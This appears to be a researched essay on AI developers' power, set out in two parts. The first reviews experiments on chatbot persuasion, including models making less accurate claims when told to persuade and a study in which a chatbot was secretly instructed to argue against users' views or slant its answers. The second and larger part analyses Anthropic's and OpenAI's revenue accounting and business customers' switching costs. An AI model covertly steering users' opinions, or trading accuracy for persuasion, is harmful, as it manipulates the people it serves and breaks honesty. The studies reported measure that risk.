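Developers control both the final stage of training and the standing instructions. Using personal information made models only slightly more persuasive, which suggests that knowing a great deal about users, as Google and Meta do, is less of an advantage than many people fear, at least within a single conversation. A small open-weight model was as persuasive as a version of GPT-4o when a second model picked its most persuasive reply at each turn. Unlike the owner of a small model, though, a frontier developer already has hundreds of millions of people talking to its chatbot.

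Persuasive models were also less accurate. When researchers told GPT-4o to use information, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The models seemed to persuade through the number of claims they made, and false claims were no more persuasive than true ones.

In a follow-up, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared models with 56 elite debaters, including four former world champions, who were paid to prepare. The debaters moved opinions by 8.3 points, and the models moved them by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. Canvassers from a British fundraising firm did worse than the debaters. Coaching the debaters with the model that had beaten them narrowed the gap but did not close it. The models lost their advantage over the coached debaters only when the researchers limited the models' messages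 to about 50 words each, written at human speed.

Most of these effects had faded when the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later. The models' effect had fallen from 12.9 to 1.9 points, while the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. In a separate test, models got people to give far more of a £1 bonus to charity than canvassers did, but about four and a half months later neither had a detectable effect on a new donation.

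An AI developer that can change people's opinions may not be equally able to change their behaviour. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) measured behaviour such as signing real petitions and found sizeable effects. However, Hackenburg and Wagner's team point out that effects on attitudes and behaviour can be uncorrelated, and that information-dense conversations, which shift opinions most, were worse at producing political action.

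### Persuasion in ordinary use

Nearly all of this evidence comes from studies that paid people to discuss an assigned topic with a chatbot instructed to persuade them. Critics object that such studies overstate how persuasive a chatbot could be in everyday life. In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) point out that people must receive a message before they can accept it, and a survey experiment guarantees that they receive it. When the researchers ran advertisements on Meta's platforms offering people a dollar to chat with a political chatbot, 8,253 people saw the offer and 73 wrote at least two messages.

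Chen and colleagues estimated that a campaign would spend $48 to $74 per persuaded voter with a chatbot and $100 with video advertisements. That ranking is fragile because it depends on how much of each method's effect in an experiment would survive in real life. Twelve experts guessed this share for video, and their median answer was 14%. The researchers used the lowest answer, 1%, for video but assumed that the chatbot would lose none of its effect. With 14% instead, video would cost about $7 per voter, far less than the chatbot. More importantly here, a campaign has to buy its audience, while a developer such as OpenAI or Google already has one and instead faces the difficulty of getting the topic to come up.

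Velez and colleagues tested that case directly. They built their own chatbot and had 3,160 American voters use it for four weeks to get used to it. For the next eight weeks, they secretly instructed one group's chatbot to argue against each user's view of universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever the subject fitted naturally into the conversation. Everyone else used the ordinary chatbot, and at the end some of them had a single, openly persuasive conversation like those in the survey experiments.

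Eight weeks of hidden persuasion shifted opinion by 0.034 standard deviations (a measure of how widely opinions vary). The single open conversation shifted it by 0.36, about ten times as much. Support for a payment of $1,500 a month shifted by 21 percentage points with the open conversation and by 1 point with hidden persuasion, which was too small to distinguish from zero.

Part of the explanation is that the subject rarely came up. The chatbot mentioned a basic income in only 3.4% of the group's conversations, and 40% of participants never encountered it, even though the researchers had added features that encouraged talk about the economy. But this can't be the whole explanation, because the estimated effect was only 0.068 standard deviations even among people who did receive an argument because of the hidden instruction. A typical mention was 54 words long in a conversation about something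 else, compared with 212 words in the open conversation.

The third of participants whose habits gave the most opportunities for persuasion had more than twice as many persuasive conversations as the third with the fewest opportunities, but the effect on them was no larger. At least for brief, hidden arguments, ChatGPT's lead in sessions may therefore give OpenAI little more influence over opinion than its lead in users does.

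The objection has good replies. Velez and colleagues deliberately kept the chatbot restrained and changed only its instructions, whereas a developer could also train a model to persuade. In a further test, they paid participants to discuss social media with a chatbot that was secretly biased in its favour. Opinion moved by 0.168 standard deviations, about five times the effect of the hidden arguments about a basic income, and more than half of the shift remained three weeks later. The payment makes this test less like ordinary use, but the result suggests that a slant has most effect on subjects people raise themselves. Since about half of ChatGPT messages ask for information or advice, a slant on health, money or products would have far more opportunities to influence people than one on elections. These experiments tested political opinion, so they do not measure how well a slant would work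 on those other subjects.

Small effects can also matter across a large audience. If 50 million voters who opposed a measure used a slanted chatbot and 1% of them changed sides, that would be half a million votes. The true number could be zero, since the 1-point estimate has a wide margin of error, and Velez and colleagues would expect a smaller effect on a prominent issue. They nevertheless accept that an effect of this size could matter in a close election. On this evidence, a slanted chatbot seems unlikely to convert large numbers of people suddenly, but it could slightly shift opinion on a close question.

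### How far an audience separates the developers

Models from different developers differ in how well they persuade, but they differ far more in the size of their audiences. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) compared models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, and Velez and colleagues cite it as finding that Anthropic's tend to be the most persuasive. In the 2025 experiments by Hackenburg's team, the later version of GPT-4o moved opinions by 11.8 points and xAI's Grok 3 by 9.1, a ratio of 1.3 to one. ChatGPT has more than four times as many users as Claude by Sensor Tower's count, and more than nine times as many as Grok by the companies' own. Audience size is therefore a better sign of which developer could sway the most people than any test of persuasiveness, provided that it includes people who encounter a model through search or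 social media.

Developers can also influence opinion without arguing for anything themselves. In their follow-up study, Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that if campaigns on both sides come to depend on the same few models, the developers could tilt the contest by deciding which positions their models will argue for. Equal access to the models would not prevent this. This power would depend on which models the campaigns used, so the number of ordinary chatbot users would be a poor guide to it.

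People's ability to leave is the main restraint on a developer that tried to exploit its audience. Chatbot users have changed services quickly in the past year. Claude's share of daily chatbot app users in the United States rose from 1.3% in December 2025 to 16.6% in July 2026, then fell to 14.4% in August, according to Apptopia. In March, after OpenAI reached an agreement with the US Department of War, Americans uninstalled ChatGPT at about triple the average rate, and Huang found that many of them appeared to switch to Claude. In Emerson's terms, such users depend little on any one developer, especially if they already have a second chatbot on their phones.

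A blatant slant gives users a reason to leave. In May 2025, for example, Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and other unrelated subjects. A subtler slant is harder to spot, but in Velez and colleagues' experiment, participants whose chatbot had hidden instructions were slightly more likely to rate it as biased and slightly less willing to keep using it or recommend it. They still used it about as much as the other participants did over the eight weeks.

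## Revenue figures and how accounting choices change them

Anthropic has far fewer users than OpenAI but considerably higher revenue. The exact revenue gap is harder to establish because the companies' latest figures are for different dates and they disagree about whether to count money that cloud providers keep.

### Recognised revenue and run-rate revenue

Recognised revenue is the money a company enters in its accounts as it delivers what customers have bought. If someone pays $240 on 1 December for a year's subscription, the developer recognises $20 in December and $20 in each of the next eleven months. American companies follow a common set of rules, generally accepted accounting principles (GAAP), which leave some room for judgement.

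Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue*, gives Anthropic's recognised revenue since it began selling its models: $41 million in 2023, $386 million in 2024 and $4.585 billion in 2025. When a company grows this fast, last year's revenue is badly out of date by the time anyone reads it, so developers usually announce run-rate revenue instead. Anthropic calculates it from two recent amounts, according to Ehsan (2026), in *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped*:

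run-rate revenue = (usage charges over the last 28 days × 13) + (one month's subscription charges × 12)

Thirteen periods of 28 days make 364 days, almost a full year, and each period contains exactly four weekends, so the figure doesn't dip just because a month had five. If a developer took $100 million in usage charges over four weeks and $20 million in monthly subscriptions, its run rate would be $1.54 billion (13 × $100 million plus 12 × $20 million), though it had earned only about $120 million in that time. OpenAI annualises its recent sales in roughly the same way, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI's revenue chasm, explained*.

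Anthropic's run rate at the end of 2025 was about $9 billion, nearly twice the revenue it recognised that year. Both figures were correct, but the run rate was based only on revenue at the end of the year, while the annual total included the early months, when revenue was much lower.

The $81 billion run rate that Anthropic reported for 31 October 2026 is likewise well above four times its quarterly revenue. In mid-October, Wheatley (2026) reported in *Ahead of IPO, Anthropic reveals its revenue grew 45% sequentially to $16.8B* that revenue for the third quarter (July to September) was $16.8 billion. The company later filed a figure of $16.956 billion, which is $67.8 billion when multiplied by four. Ehsan calculates that the run rate was about $71 billion on 30 September. So about $3 billion of the $13 billion difference arose because sales were higher at the end of the quarter than on average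 during it, and the other $10 billion came from growth in October.

A run rate can mislead if the recent month was unusual. A consultant told Axios that a client had spent half a billion dollars on Claude in a single month after failing to set usage limits for its employees. The programmer and blogger Willison (2026) pointed out that a month like that adds $6 billion to an annualised figure. Anthropic warned investors that holidays can move its run rate, that the figure may include charges to customers who later turn out to have broken the usage rules, and that it is not a forecast. EconoTimes adds that no outside party has verified the internal data behind the figure.

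Some critics dismissed Anthropic's run rates because the company had produced them itself. Willison replied in May that Anthropic had published them while raising money, when lying to investors would be fraud, and that its accounts would soon come out. The accounts have since roughly matched the run rates. Anthropic announced in May that its run rate had passed $47 billion, and its second-quarter revenue of $11.555 billion, times four, is $46.2 billion. Third-quarter revenue, also times four, is $67.8 billion, which falls between the run rates for the end of July ($65 billion) and the end of September. Anthropic's run rates therefore seem to describe its recent sales fairly, but they don't measure what it has earned over a year or guarantee what it will earn.

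### Profit and loss

A company makes an operating profit if its revenue exceeds the costs of running the business, such as chips and staff. Anthropic made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter of 2026 but an operating loss of $567 million in the third, although its revenue had grown by almost half. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the company attributed the loss mainly to $5.0 billion of computing power rented at short notice, at much higher prices than under its long contracts, and to $2.0 billion of charges for matching employees' charitable donations.

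Anthropic also publishes an adjusted operating profit, which excludes the donation charges and the cost of paying staff in shares. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that this profit was about $2.5 billion in the third quarter, or 15% of revenue, down from 19% in the second.

Yet its net loss, which also includes financing costs and changes in the value of what it owes, was $23.3 billion. Nearly all of that came from convertible notes and similar agreements, which let investors convert their investment into shares. When the company becomes more valuable, those future shares do too, and accounting rules treat the increase as a loss even though no cash leaves the company. The same effect accounts for $72.4 billion of Anthropic's $80.7 billion net loss in the first half of the year. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic had a positive cash flow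 of $3.9 billion in those six months.

OpenAI's losses are more ordinary. *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026) reports that the company had an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion on revenue of $10 billion in the third quarter. It therefore spent about $2.09 for every dollar of revenue, down from $2.50 in the second quarter.

Adding OpenAI's loss to its revenue puts its costs for the quarter at about $20.9 billion, compared with about $14.5 billion for Anthropic on its own adjusted basis. The gap is large, even though the companies may leave different items out of their adjusted figures. OpenAI spent roughly $6 billion more than Anthropic while earning $7 billion less, and could do so because investors had supplied the money. As long as investors are willing to cover such losses, revenue is a poor guide to how much a developer can spend.

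### How Anthropic overtook OpenAI

In December 2025, Dario Amodei told Fortune that Anthropic overtaking OpenAI in revenue within a year was "maybe even the most likely" outcome (Fortune, 2026). Anthropic's revenue run rate was then less than half of OpenAI's.

In February 2026, Epoch AI estimated when Anthropic's revenue run rate would pass OpenAI's. It fitted a constant growth rate to each company's run rates since they first reached $1 billion, which gave growth of about 3.4-fold a year for OpenAI and tenfold for Anthropic. The fitted curves crossed in August 2026 at roughly $43 billion, with a 90% interval from February 2026 to April 2027. That interval covered only statistical noise in the data, and Epoch AI warned that such growth often slows as companies get larger. It found weak evidence that Anthropic's growth had already slowed to about sevenfold a year, which would have delayed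 the crossover until December. The companies themselves were reportedly budgeting for even slower revenue growth in 2026, 2.2-fold at OpenAI and fourfold or less at Anthropic.

Anthropic's growth then sped up:

| Date | Anthropic's run rate | OpenAI's run rate |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2025 | about $9 billion | about $21 billion |
| Early April 2026 | $30 billion | about $25 billion |
| End of July to mid-August | $65 billion | just over $40 billion |
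| End of September | about $71 billion | about $50 billion |
| End of October | $81 billion | – |

The first two OpenAI figures were calculated by subtraction from the two companies' combined totals in *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026). You and Bye warn against taking the exact dates and amounts literally. The August figure comes from an internal message by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, according to Axios (*Anthropic's revenue run rate reportedly surpasses $65 billion pre-IPO*, 2026).

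By these figures, the crossover came around the start of April, four months before Epoch AI's central date but within its interval. Revenue at the crossover was also much lower than Epoch AI had projected. Anthropic's run rate more than tripled in the first quarter of 2026, whereas the tenfold trend would have multiplied it by about 1.8.

Recognised revenue gives nearly the same date for Anthropic overtaking OpenAI. OpenAI's revenue was $6.7 billion in the second quarter, 18% higher than in the first, which implies about $5.7 billion for January to March. Anthropic's revenue rose from $4.7 billion in the first quarter to $11.6 billion in the second, moving from about a sixth below OpenAI's to more than two-thirds above it.

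Coding agents probably explain much of this. You and Bye suggest that these agents became good enough for much more work around the time Anthropic released its model Opus 4.5 in late 2025. Agents use far more tokens than conversations do, and Anthropic was well placed to benefit because it earns most of its revenue by charging per token, as MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026) reports.

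Anthropic's relative lead stopped growing over the summer. Its revenue rose 47% in the third quarter, after rising 144% in the second, while OpenAI's rose almost 50%. Anthropic therefore had about 1.7 times OpenAI's revenue in both quarters. Late in the summer OpenAI was growing faster, helped by new models, steep price cuts and more sales of agents. Mowshowitz blamed Anthropic's slower growth partly on users' dislike of several of its models, and expected growth to pick up again in the fourth quarter. Anthropic's run rate rose 14% in October, but we would need OpenAI's figure for the same month to tell whether Anthropic's relative lead grew.

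### A $100 sale through a cloud provider

Suppose a business pays Amazon $100 to use Claude, and Amazon keeps $16 as its fee. Under gross accounting, Anthropic records $100 of revenue and $16 of expenses. Under net accounting, it would record $84 of revenue and no expense for the fee. Either way, it has $84 left for its other costs, so the choice changes its reported revenue but not its profit.

Anthropic uses gross accounting for sales through partners, which means it counts the full amount customers pay as revenue. OpenAI records only its own share of certain sales through partners such as Microsoft. Both comply with GAAP, under which the method depends on whether the developer is the "principal" in the sale or an "agent". A principal controls the service and is responsible for delivering it to the customer, while an agent helps someone else make the sale. For example, a baker who sells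 bread through a market stall and pays the stallholder a commission is a principal, and would count the full price of each loaf. If the stallholder bought the bread and resold it, the baker would count only what the stallholder paid.

Contracts between AI developers and cloud providers are less clear-cut. Francine McKenna, an accounting professor, told Axios that two companies with the same business model can reach different conclusions about how to report revenue, depending on their contracts and the case they make to the US Securities and Exchange Commission. OpenAI has told its investors and employees that Anthropic's method inflates its revenue by billions of dollars. Anthropic has replied that it is the principal and follows established rules.

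Figures from Anthropic's confidential draft filing, which Reuters obtained, make it possible to estimate the inflation. 龙, in *Anthropic 2万亿美元IPO自揭软肋*, relays them in Chinese. In 2025 Anthropic made about $2.16 billion of sales through Amazon and Google, or 47% of its revenue. Reuters calculated that it paid them about $351 million for this, roughly 16 cents per dollar. The share of all revenue that went to the two cloud providers was therefore:

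0.47 × 0.16 ≈ 0.075, or 7.5%

A person familiar with Anthropic's finances gave Axios a similar range, saying net accounting would reduce Anthropic's revenue by 6% to 10%. OpenAI's complaint is thus correct about the amount, since 7.5% of $81 billion is about $6 billion. But this adjustment removes only a fifth of the $31 billion gap between the companies' reported run rates.

### How OpenAI's $70 billion became $50 billion

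In September 2026 Axios and other outlets reported that OpenAI's annualised revenue was $70 billion, almost level with Anthropic's. On 8 October *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (Mills, 2026) put the figure at $50 billion. The difference came from accounting, not from a loss of customers. Investors had asked for a number they could compare directly with Anthropic's, so OpenAI had "grossed up" its revenue by adding the money that partners keep. The press then reported the result as though it were OpenAI's usual figure. In November OpenAI told investors that it had ended September at roughly $50 billion.

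The episode allows three comparisons. The table gives Anthropic's figures for two dates because OpenAI's figures are for September and Anthropic's grew by about $10 billion in October alone.

| Accounting method | Anthropic, 31 October | Anthropic, 30 September | OpenAI, September |
|---|---|---|---|
| As each company reports | $81 billion | about $71 billion | about $50 billion |
| Both gross | $81 billion | about $71 billion | about $70 billion |
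| Both net | about $75 billion | about $66 billion | about $50 billion |

With the October figures, Anthropic leads OpenAI by 62% as reported, by 16% if both companies' revenue is counted gross and by 50% if both are counted net. Using September figures for both reduces these leads to about 42%, 1% and 31%. The date therefore matters about as much as the accounting. Counting both gross is most favourable to OpenAI, and by that measure the two companies were practically level at the end of September.

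That comparison is also the least secure, because $20 billion is a surprisingly large adjustment. If OpenAI's partners kept 16 cents per dollar, as Anthropic's did, they would have needed $125 billion in sales to keep $20 billion, but OpenAI's grossed-up total was only $70 billion. Either partners keep a much larger part of what customers pay for OpenAI's models, or the $70 billion includes something besides their share. OpenAI gave the figure to investors without publishing the calculation, so outsiders can't tell which.

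The net comparison is more reliable, since the adjustment is small and two sources roughly agree on it. Its main weakness is that the 47% share of sales and the 16-cent fee both date from 2025, before Anthropic's sales multiplied. The share has barely changed. Cloud marketplaces, now including Microsoft's, brought in 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google’s $10 Billion Option* (2026). The fee may have changed more, but even at 25 cents per dollar, Anthropic's net run rate for October would be about $71 billion, still far above $50 billion.

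Gross accounting might also change the date when Anthropic's run rate passed OpenAI's. If partners' share of OpenAI's sales was as large in April as in September, OpenAI's gross run rate in April was about $35 billion, compared with Anthropic's $30 billion. Anthropic would still have passed OpenAI, probably in April or May, because its run rate had reached $47 billion by May.

Gross revenue is better evidence of how much customers will pay for a developer's models, since they pay the full $100, while net revenue is better evidence of what the developer can spend on chips and researchers.

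### What revenue shows and what it leaves out

Paying for a model is stronger evidence that it matters to someone than visiting a free website. By You and Bye's estimate, customers worldwide were paying almost $10 billion a month for Claude and GPT models in August 2026. This doesn't establish that they depend on these models in Emerson's sense, because someone may pay a high price for a service they could replace within a day.

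Revenue also pays for the next generation of models. According to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion, more than half of its revenue, on computing power and related infrastructure in the third quarter. In the loop that You and Bye describe, better models bring in more revenue, which buys more computing power, which helps produce better models. A developer with high revenue can sustain this loop with less money from investors, and so has less need to do what they want.

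OpenAI's free users add to its revenue only if they see advertisements, but if OpenAI slanted ChatGPT's replies, the slant would reach them as well as subscribers. Revenue would be a particularly bad measure of that influence, because a developer could enlarge its audience and earn less by making more of its product free.

Price cuts cause a similar problem. Anthropic estimated that lower prices on new models and contractual discounts reduced its revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters. Its revenue rose by $5.4 billion, so it would have risen by about $6 billion with the same use at the old prices. If a developer halves its prices and customers use its models twice as much, revenue stays the same even though people rely on the models for more of their work.

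Investors can also subsidise prices. OpenAI's losses don't prove that it sells any particular service below cost, because much of its computing power goes to research and development. Free use is a clearer case of subsidy, and some of OpenAI's users may stay only as long as investors or advertisers pay for it.

Google and Meta don't report their AI income separately, which is the largest omission in the revenue figures. If a Google model improves search results and people click on more advertisements, the gain appears as advertising revenue. Google's cloud division grew 103% in the third quarter, but its revenue includes chip rentals to other companies as well as Gemini sales. Google's AI income could be larger than Anthropic's, but readers can't determine this from published figures.

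Amazon and Google own large stakes in Anthropic and sell it computing power, so some of the money they invest comes back to them as cloud revenue. Ehsan points out that this makes it hard to know how much their cloud businesses would have grown without the investments. Amazon's cloud division had revenue of $46 billion in the third quarter, but Amazon does not disclose how much came from Anthropic.

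### The whole industry and China's developers

You and Bye cite an estimate by the research group Exponential View that the generative AI industry's run rate was about $175 billion in June 2026 and approaching $200 billion by August. The estimate is "deduplicated", meaning that it tries to count each customer's payment only once, even when the money passes through several companies. Without this step, $100 that a business pays for Claude through Amazon could be counted twice, once in Amazon's sales and once in Anthropic's.

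Anthropic and OpenAI had a combined run rate of about $105 billion in August, a little over half of the industry's total. Their exact share is uncertain because the $105 billion combines Anthropic's gross revenue with OpenAI's net revenue. The combined figure was about $30 billion at the start of the year, so it grew to 3.5 times that amount in under eight months.

Epoch AI estimates that China's six leading AI firms earn about a tenth as much as those two. At the August rate, that would put the Chinese firms' AI revenue at roughly $10 billion a year. The money comes from consumer apps, access to models, work for businesses and governments, licensing fees, and indirect gains in cloud computing and advertising.

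## Business customers, cloud partners and who depends on whom

A developer can earn a lot from business customers and still have little power over them if they can easily leave. It has power over a customer only if leaving would be worse for that customer than accepting higher prices or worse terms. Economists call the expense and trouble of leaving a switching cost. This cost is close to zero for a shop that uses Claude to draft marketing emails, and high for a hospital that has rebuilt its record-keeping around one model.

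Business customers can also have power over developers, since in Emerson's theory each side's power comes from the other side's lack of alternatives. A buyer that provides an eighth of a developer's revenue and can move to a rival at short notice can demand discounts or priority access to scarce computing power.

### Counting customers and counting dollars

Two measures of business market share dominate the discussion. One counts customers and the other estimates how much they spend.

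The first comes from Ramp, an American company that provides businesses with payment cards and bill-paying software. Ramp uses merchant names and the details on receipts and bills to calculate its AI Index, the share of businesses that paid for an AI product in a given month. The index covers more than 85,000 US businesses, according to *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026). Ramp's lead economist reported that in October 2026, 44.8% of these businesses paid Anthropic, 40.6% paid OpenAI and 6.3% paid SpaceXAI (Kharazian, 2026, *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1*).

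Ramp's customers are probably keener on AI than most firms, a criticism that Ramp calls fair. Benaich compares the share of Ramp's customers paying for any AI product in September, 55.9%, with a representative US Census Bureau survey from the spring, in which 19.8% of businesses had used AI in the previous two weeks. The differences in timing and between use and payment seem unlikely to explain the whole gap.

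The payments that Ramp can't see matter more for ranking developers. Ramp misses free tools and employees' personal accounts. In a survey by Epoch AI, 36% of people who had used AI in the past week had used it for work, but only about 18% said their job gave them access to a chatbot. Ramp also leaves out large companies that use other payment providers. Marshall (2026) points out in *69% of enterprises that install OpenAI's agent platform make it primary* that such companies often buy models through a cloud provider. Leaving out personal accounts probably undercounts ChatGPT more, because it has the larger audience, while leaving out cloud purchases may undercount Claude more.

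The venture capital firm Menlo Ventures estimates in its yearly report on business AI, *2026* (2026), that Anthropic receives 55% of what businesses spend on models through APIs, OpenAI 31% and Google 9%. Menlo combines a survey with modelled revenue figures. In September the polling company Morning Consult questioned 400 American business decision-makers responsible for more than $4 billion of AI spending, according to the Chinese news site 观察者网 in *美国企业开源模型账单，89%付给中国AI* (2026). That averages over $10 million each, so large buyers weigh heavily in the results.

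Menlo has an obvious interest in the result because it invests in Anthropic. It also invests in OpenRouter, which supplied the report's data on agents, as THE Journal's *Enterprise AI Spending Outpaces Adoption Growth, Report Finds* (2026) notes. The companies' own figures allow a rough check. Anthropic had revenue of about $17 billion in the third quarter. If 80% of it came from businesses paying by use, as in the first half of the year, those businesses paid about $13.6 billion. OpenAI had revenue of $10 billion, more than half of it from businesses, according to Rike and Buchanan (2026) in *AI to ROI News & Analysis*. Anthropic's business revenue was therefore probably at least twice OpenAI's, while the shares Menlo reported give a ratio of 1.8. The figures aren't fully comparable, since OpenAI's include subscriptions and leave out what its partners keep, but they give no sign that Menlo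 exaggerated Anthropic's lead.

The two measures had different leaders at the start of 2026. OpenAI had 35.9% of firms on Ramp in January, far ahead of Anthropic's 19.5% (Kharazian 2026, *Anthropic's breakout month*). Menlo estimated that Anthropic already led in 2025, with 40% of spending to OpenAI's 27%.

Kharazian found in Ramp's data that about 1% of businesses provide 80% of the revenue that OpenAI and Anthropic get. Firms in that top 1% spend a median of $10,200 per employee per month on AI, while the median firm spends $16.32. Adoption measures count each firm once, so a developer that won only these heavy spenders would have about 1% of firms but about four-fifths of spending. Most of these firms are venture-backed companies in technology, finance and technical services, and engineering teams account for 72% of the spending that Ramp can assign to a department. Anthropic's strength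 in coding agents would therefore have shown up in spending well before it showed up in the number of customers.

Anthropic passed OpenAI on Ramp's measure of business adoption in April, by 34.4% to 32.3%, according to Axios' *Anthropic overtakes OpenAI in workplace AI adoption* (2026). But in *Anthropic beats OpenAI on business adoption*, Ramp warned readers not to treat Anthropic as the definitive leader.

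The technology news site VentureBeat got different results when it surveyed organisations with at least 100 employees. In August it asked which platform they mainly used to run AI agents, and OpenAI came first. In September it asked which companies' AI services they used in production, and Google came first (VentureBeat's *VB Pulse AI Infrastructure and Compute Report* (2026)).

| What the figure measures | Period | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google | Source |
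|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US firms on Ramp that paid the developer | January 2026 | 19.5% | 35.9% | 4.5% | Kharazian |
| US firms on Ramp that paid the developer | October 2026 | 44.8% | 40.6% | – | Kharazian |
| Business spending through APIs | 2025 | 40% | 27% | 21% | Menlo Ventures |
| Business spending through APIs | 2026 | 55% | 31% | 9% | Menlo Ventures |
| Main platform for running agents | August 2026 | 11% | 33% | 24% | Marshall |
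| Use in production | September 2026 | – | 41% | 68% | VentureBeat |

The last two rows are the weakest evidence. Google's 68% includes customers of its cloud service who may not use Gemini. Respondents to the August survey chose to take part, and only 162 named a main platform. The leader has also changed from one sample to the next, with Anthropic first in June and Microsoft first in July.

### What customers have promised to buy

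Market share on any of these measures describes what customers did last month or last year. Anthropic's October 2026 Form S-1 gives better evidence of whether they have to stay. Businesses paying by use provided about $13.1 billion of the company's $16.28 billion revenue in the first half of the year. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) reports that much of this revenue has no long-term commitment behind it, and that contracts let customers cut their usage or leave with little or no notice.

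At the end of June, Anthropic had about $10.8 billion in "remaining performance obligations", which is revenue it has still to earn from customers who have paid in advance or signed contracts they can't cancel, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Lists Remaining Performance Obligations and Commitments* (2026). That is less than two months' revenue at the third quarter's rate of sales.

Anthropic's commitments to its suppliers last much longer. Rijo reports that by the time of its amended filing, the company had committed to spend $895.4 billion on computing power. That is about 83 times what its customers had committed to buy. The comparison is a little unfair because some of the supply contracts last until the mid-2030s, but even over ten years the commitments would average about $90 billion a year. If half of Anthropic's customers left, it would still owe much of this money.

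Anthropic is trying to make it harder for its business customers to leave. Kahn notes that it increasingly offers lower prices to businesses that sign multi-year contracts with a minimum spend. Anthropic gives up some revenue in exchange for that commitment.

A few buyers have had more leverage than the rest. Two customers each provided 12% of Anthropic's revenue in 2025, or about $550 million apiece, according to *Anthropic招股书，全招了* (程, 2026), which draws on Reuters reporting. Anthropic did not name them. Some investors have guessed that they are Cursor and GitHub Copilot, coding tools built on other companies' models, but this is unconfirmed. Both tools also offer models from OpenAI and Google, so either could steer its users away from Claude and stay in business. Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was more than triple that of all of 2025, so these two customers now provide a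 smaller share of it unless their spending has grown as fast.

Cursor has also gone further in reducing its reliance on suppliers. It has taken a Chinese open-weight model and trained it further for its own purposes, according to 观察者网. Emerson expected this kind of response from a party that feels too dependent. Such training is still rare. Only 10% of the AI developers in Menlo's survey do it, and nearly all of them rely on outside help.

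### How hard it is to switch

Many businesses already pay for more than one developer's models. Ramp's October figures show how many this must be at least. Only 56.8% of businesses paid for any AI product, so the firms paying Anthropic and the firms paying OpenAI must overlap:

44.8% + 40.6% − 56.8% = 28.6%

At least 28.6% of businesses therefore paid both companies. That is half of all firms that paid for AI, and nearly two-thirds of Anthropic's customers. In January, 16% of businesses paid both, up from 8% a year earlier.

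Kharazian offered two explanations for this overlap when it was smaller. Different teams may prefer different models, with engineers using one and the sales team another. Or firms may be trying out a second supplier before settling on one, in which case the overlap should shrink. The overlap has since grown by at least three-quarters, which favours the first explanation so far.

A firm that pays two AI suppliers can still depend on each of them. When its engineers use only Claude and its sales staff use only ChatGPT, dropping Claude over a price rise would still require the engineers to adapt. But the firm would already have an OpenAI contract, a completed security review and colleagues who know the product, so switching would be easier than for a firm starting from nothing.

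Agents could make switching developers harder again. A person who uses a chatbot to draft a letter can paste the same request into a rival chatbot, but an agent that handles refunds needs software to control which step comes next, which records it may open and what happens if a step fails. If the developer supplies that software as well as the model, a customer who leaves has to rebuild the rules, permissions and tests that go with it.

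In Marshall's data, OpenAI appears to have gone further than Anthropic in becoming this kind of supplier. Of 75 enterprises that used OpenAI's agent tools, 52 (69%) made them their main platform, compared with 17 of the 45 (38%) that used Anthropic's. If the pattern holds in larger samples, OpenAI's typical agent customer could depend on it more than Anthropic's does, even though Anthropic earns more from businesses. Asked for their main worry about letting a model developer control this software, 28% of customers chose inflexibility across models and tools, and 16% chose being locked in to one supplier.

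Evidence from prices and spending suggests that few customers feel locked in yet. The average price that Ramp's customers paid per million tokens fell 21% in one month in the autumn. A seller has little reason to cut prices for customers who can't easily leave, though it may do so to attract new ones, and the average also falls when customers choose cheaper models. Newcomers can still win customers. The share of Ramp's businesses paying SpaceXAI rose from 4.1% to 6.3% in October. *Addressing myths on business AI spend* (Kharazian, 2026) reports that spending on OpenAI fell 6.2% in November, while spending on Anthropic rose 5.5%.

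Customers may also refuse terms they dislike. Mowshowitz cites problems with how Anthropic's Fable model retains customers' data as one reason for its weak summer.

Open-weight models strengthen customers' bargaining position even when few customers switch, because the option of switching can hold down the price of closed models. Menlo estimates that open models process 19% of the tokens US businesses use but receive only 4% of the spending, because they cost about $0.13 per million tokens and closed models cost about $0.70. Ramp's *Our latest data on China vs. the American AI Labs* found no visible loss of customers at OpenAI or Anthropic to Chinese models, most of which are open. Kharazian still thinks open models limit what the large developers can charge by far more than their market share implies, and compares them to low-cost airlines.

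The limit is looser for difficult work. The most expensive models accounted for 69.5% of spending among Ramp's customers in October, and firms shift towards these models as they gain experience with AI. As long as a developer's model is clearly better, it can keep its customers without any contract.

### The four roles of Amazon and Google

Anthropic is less protected against its cloud partners than its customers are against Anthropic. Its prospectus says Amazon, Google and Microsoft "simultaneously serve as our investors, customers, distribution partners, and competitors". They also supply Anthropic's computing power. Amazon and Google are the most important of the three.

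Amazon held 14.6% of Anthropic and Google held 13.4% when trading began in November, according to *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO* (Lichtenberg, 2026). At the offering price, these stakes were worth about $161 billion and $147 billion. Anthropic (2026) announced a day later that its underwriters had bought another 147 million shares, which could have reduced the percentages only very slightly. Amazon also owns notes that would raise its stake to 23.6% if it converted them all, but a cap currently prevents this.

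These shares are all Class N stock, which Anthropic issues to its strategic partners. Class N has the same claim on profits as ordinary shares but generally carries no vote in electing directors. According to Anthropic, the shares usually gain votes if the partner sells them to an unrelated buyer, so a buyer of Google's stake could get votes that Google doesn't have.

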